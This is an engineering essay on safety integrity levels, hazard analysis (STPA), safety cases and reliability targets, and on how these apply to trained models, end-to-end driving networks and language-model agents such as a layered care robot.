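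A narrower safety function avoids part of this problem, because it does not have to define everything a good system would do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written by Heidy Khlaaf in 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, separates what a system should achieve from the harm it must not cause. Its example is an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

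Engineers can measure whether a lane change forced the car behind to brake at 3 metres per second squared without agreeing on what a good lane change looks like. They can also require a car to stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists and count every breach on a test track with a separate laser scanner. The car's model still has to recognise the cyclist, and nobody can list every appearance a cyclist may have, but engineers can check afterwards whether the car came too close. The lack of a complete specification is therefore a stronger objection to a target for the model than to a target for the function.

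Defining a narrower function does not help where the harm has no simple measure. For example, a language model that summarises plant data for operators may leave out a critical reading, and there may be no agreed list of what a good summary contains. Engineers can still set a target for what the operator has to do, such as starting a cooling pump within ten minutes, and treat a misleading summary as one possible cause of failure. They then need evidence of how operators perform with the summaries, including the bad ones.

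### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be calculated from the reliability of its parts. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software treated a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as contact with the ground and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Such signals were normal for the legs, and the software responded as its programmers had intended.

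The pressure vessel example illustrates the same problem with invented numbers. Suppose one pump fills two vessels, and each must stay below 10 bar. Each has a shutdown function that trips at 9.7 bar and stops the gas within 5 seconds. The engineers specified each function for a pressure rise of 0.05 bar a second, so the pressure should peak at 9.95 bar at most. When the first vessel's function closes its valve, the pump's whole flow goes to the second vessel, where the pressure then rises at 0.1 bar a second. The second function also trips at 9.7 bar and stops the gas within 5 seconds, but the pressure can reach 10.2 bar even though both functions meet their requirements.

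Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such cases in four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
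4. They look for reasons why this might happen, such as a controller with a wrong picture of the equipment, and write constraints to prevent it.

In the third step, the analysts would ask when closing the first vessel's valve could be hazardous, and would find a case because the vessels share a pump. They could then lower the trip point to 9.4 bar, which would keep the peak at 9.9 bar, or add a function that stops the pump whenever either valve closes. STPA does not determine how often the corrected or new safety function may fail, so the engineers still have to set a target for it.

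This suggests that STPA is more useful for finding missing functions than for replacing targets, although Leveson's own position is more radical. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* also treats STPA as an addition to SIL targets, needed for behaviour that emerges from complex interactions. The paper is more critical of failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail, because that method misses failures that emerge only at system level.

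Safety functions can themselves create hazards. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) gives the example of a fire protection system. Missing a fire is dangerous, but a false alarm could also cause a panicked evacuation of a nightclub, and a false discharge could release the extinguishing agent into a room full of people. An analyst who asks only how reliably the system puts out fires will miss both of these hazards. The remedy is again to add another function with its own target, such as preventing a discharge when there is no fire.

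AI makes any hazard analysis harder. Many methods require analysts to know how each component responds to its inputs, and Adelard considers this knowledge mostly unobtainable for a trained model. STPA needs less of it, because analysts can ask which commands would be hazardous without knowing why the model might give them. This works well for a model that controls one valve, but becomes much harder as the model gains autonomy, because the number of possible command sequences grows quickly. Adelard recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for systems with limited control, such as one that adjusts a single setting within fixed bounds, before attempting the same for fully autonomous ones.

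### Integrity levels as misused labels

Engineers criticised integrity levels long before anyone proposed them for neural networks. Redmill reports that two other safety specialists, Hamilton and Rees, had warned about a false argument in which a developer who needs a SIL 2 system follows the standard's process for SIL 2 and concludes that the system is SIL 2. Following the process produces useful evidence and some confidence, but it does not establish the failure rate. iESM's *Application Note 9*, guidance that supports a handbook on engineering safety management, also warns that people tend to use safety integrity incorrectly.

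A SIL also leaves out properties that may matter more than the failure rate, such as recovery time. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart and recalibrate, and meanwhile the controllers had only an old radio system. A system that failed twice as often but recovered in ten seconds might have been safer.

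*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) finds no technical basis for linking the methods that IEC 61508 recommends at each SIL to a failure rate. Programs developed by the same process tend to have faults in proportion to their length. At three faults per thousand lines, a thousand-line program has three faults and a million-line program has 3,000, yet the developers of both can claim the same SIL.

Bishop uses a formula that connects faults to failures. If a program starts with N dangerous faults, its pattern of use stays the same, and programmers remove each fault after its first failure, then after T hours the dangerous failure rate λ satisfies

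λ ≤ N / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. Bishop applied this to a real program of 200,000 lines whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula guarantees an average of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

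The formula gives a worst case. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, far short of the 300,000 hours needed to support SIL 1 by testing alone. It was safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards limited the consequences of a failure, which is a good argument for setting the target for the complete function rather than for the software alone.

The calculation cannot be done for a trained model, because there is no N to estimate. Adelard calls the idea of a fault inside an AI component contestable. The assumption that each repair removes a fault also fails, because retraining to correct one error can introduce others.

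The National Academies describe how developers can estimate how much more training data they need by plotting a learning curve, which shows how a model's accuracy improves as the amount of data grows. This is better evidence than a table of recommended methods because it comes from measurements of the model itself. But the curve shows overall accuracy, which can be high even when the model performs poorly in rare and dangerous situations.

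Redmill and Bishop would both keep targets. Redmill points out that "SIL 2" is shorthand for a failure rate, which engineers could state directly without losing anything essential. For any component sold with a SIL, Redmill would require a small safety case describing its development, independent assessment, test results and history of use. Bishop would keep the SIL for the safety function and give software a separate index based on the expected number of dangerous faults. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 makes a similar separation by grading an element's systematic capability separately from the function's SIL, but that grade still depends largely on development methods.

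### End-to-end driving models and agents

The National Academies show a typical self-driving car as a chain in which eight vision components feed a module that combines their results, other modules plan the path, and a controller steers. Engineers can give the pedestrian detector its own requirement and test it separately. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this chain with one network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. That network may have no identifiable pedestrian detector, in which case engineers cannot allocate a share of the target to one.

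The safety function still exists, because "do not hit a pedestrian" describes what the car must do, whatever its internal design. Engineers can set the same target for it as before, but they can no longer divide that target among parts. They have to test the whole car against the full target, which requires the longest testing, and any retraining may affect every function at once. If simple sensors can detect the danger, adding a conventional safety function outside the model would again give engineers a part they can test separately.

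Agents built on language models raise the same problem in a more general form. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools or a machine. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safeguard can make an agent safe, because the information needed to check the agent's safety becomes available at different times. The paper cites a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored much lower for the safety of their behaviour (30.4%) than for the safety of what they wrote (68.4%).

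The proposal has three layers, each with its own guarantee and a probability that the guarantee holds. The example is a care robot that must visit three residents, check whether they need water and avoid disturbing their rest.

| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan fits the instruction, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
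| Operational | After the robot has estimated the state of its surroundings | Whether it may act in these conditions, and with how much autonomy | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | Collisions, contact force and safe stopping | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

The functional layer is a set of traditional safety functions. It guarantees that the robot does not collide with anything, keeps its contact force below a limit, and corrects itself or stops after any violation. Engineers could set a target for each function without knowing anything about the language model. However, the guarantee applies only if the operational layer has kept the robot within the conditions for which engineers certified it. Any component that decides whether the robot is within those conditions is therefore also part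 of the safety function, including a trained model that judges whether the corridor is bright enough.

If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each layer, the bound is 0.97. It holds even if the layers fail together, which matters because several of them may rely on the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it is wrong if all three can fail at once. Suppose an error by the shared model makes all three layers fail in 1% of runs, and they never fail otherwise. The robot is then safe in 99% of runs, but the tighter bound gives 100%.

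These probabilities are also far from integrity targets. If the robot's collision avoidance had to meet SIL 2 in continuous use and the robot carried out ten plans an hour, the collision avoidance could fail dangerously in at most one plan in 10 million. Bensalem and colleagues discuss the effect of misjudging a layer's probability by four percentage points, an error 400,000 times as large as that limit. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating the probabilities, because each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Engineers would also have to re-estimate them whenever the language model changed. To reduce shared failures, the researchers suggest building the functional layer on a model of the robot's motion that shares no parameters with the language model.

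The proposal therefore supports function-level targets for physical hazards. It helps less when a plan leaves out the hydration check. The robot would not hit anyone or exceed a force limit, but a resident might still be harmed, and only the user layer could detect the omission. Translating such instructions into rules a program can check remains an open problem.

### A safety case for the whole system

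The main alternative to a list of function targets is a single safety case for the whole system. A top claim, such as "this press is acceptably safe in this factory", rests on narrower claims about the camera, the brake, the operators and maintenance. Each narrower claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any step in the argument.

Adelard wants the case to cover what it calls the AI-modulated system, which includes the model and the machine, the people who use or supervise them, connected computer systems, outside suppliers, and earlier work such as collecting the training data. Adelard avoids the common term "AI-enabled" because it presupposes that adding AI is beneficial. For the press, the system would include the lamps that light the workspace and the people who labelled the images, because either could cause the camera to miss someone.

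Adelard draws the boundary this widely because AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications, so most of the confidence has to come from the rest of the system. The wide boundary also exposes weak safeguards. Adelard warns that designers often include a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they may be unable to notice. A safety case that relies on the supervisor to intervene needs evidence that they have enough time and information to do so.

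A safety case can also consider benefits, which a target for a single function does not include. A robot that cleans up a contaminated building may sometimes drop its load, but it also spares workers from going inside. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, and Adelard accepts that the risk AI removes may outweigh the risk it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable.

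The safety case has to state where and how people will use the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. It argues that the risks of a general-purpose model can't be assessed without a defined use, because the model has too many applications. For self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, the standard UL 4600 already calls for a safety case that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards.

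But a safety case does not remove the difficulties that make function targets hard to apply. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional cases rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. With generative models, developers discover many capabilities only after training, and the behaviour varies with the wording of a request. A supplier may also update the model outside the system owner's control, so the safety case describes a version no longer in use. Developers sometimes argue instead that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is weak support if nobody assessed the old one.

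Adelard adds that the opacity of a trained model undermines any claim to have identified all the hazards, which is essential to a safety case. A reviewer can see this gap in a good safety case, which is an advantage over a certificate that does not mention it, but a poor safety case can hide the gap in a long text.

### Where the safety case still needs numbers

"Acceptably safe" has to be defined at least partly by how often people get hurt. Suppose the camera at the press misses one person in 20, and the company argues that a gate switch makes up for it. If the switch fails on one entry in 100 and the two fail independently, both miss the same person on one entry in 2,000. Whether that is enough depends on how many people enter and how badly the press could injure them. A reviewer needs these figures to judge the argument. By providing them, the company in effect sets targets for two safety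 functions, and it has to justify the assumption of independence in the safety case.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* also needs numbers, because it ranks each hazard by severity and probability. In one example, "occasional" means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. But it leaves how to determine the probability to future research.

A single failure rate may also be inadequate for a whole function. The National Academies favour dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and verifying the system's performance in each, with lower error rates where an error would do more harm. Suppose an obstacle detector on a railway misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Its overall miss rate is 0.3%, which is within the SIL 2 band, but its miss rate in fog is too high for any SIL. If the railway extends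 the line into a foggy valley, raising the overall share of obstacles that appear in fog to 10%, the overall miss rate rises to about 2.1%, which is in the SIL 1 band.

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. The Academies want developers to redesign these components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions. Under that rule, the company would have to improve the detector's performance in fog or stop relying on it in fog, even on the original line, where the overall figure meets SIL 2.
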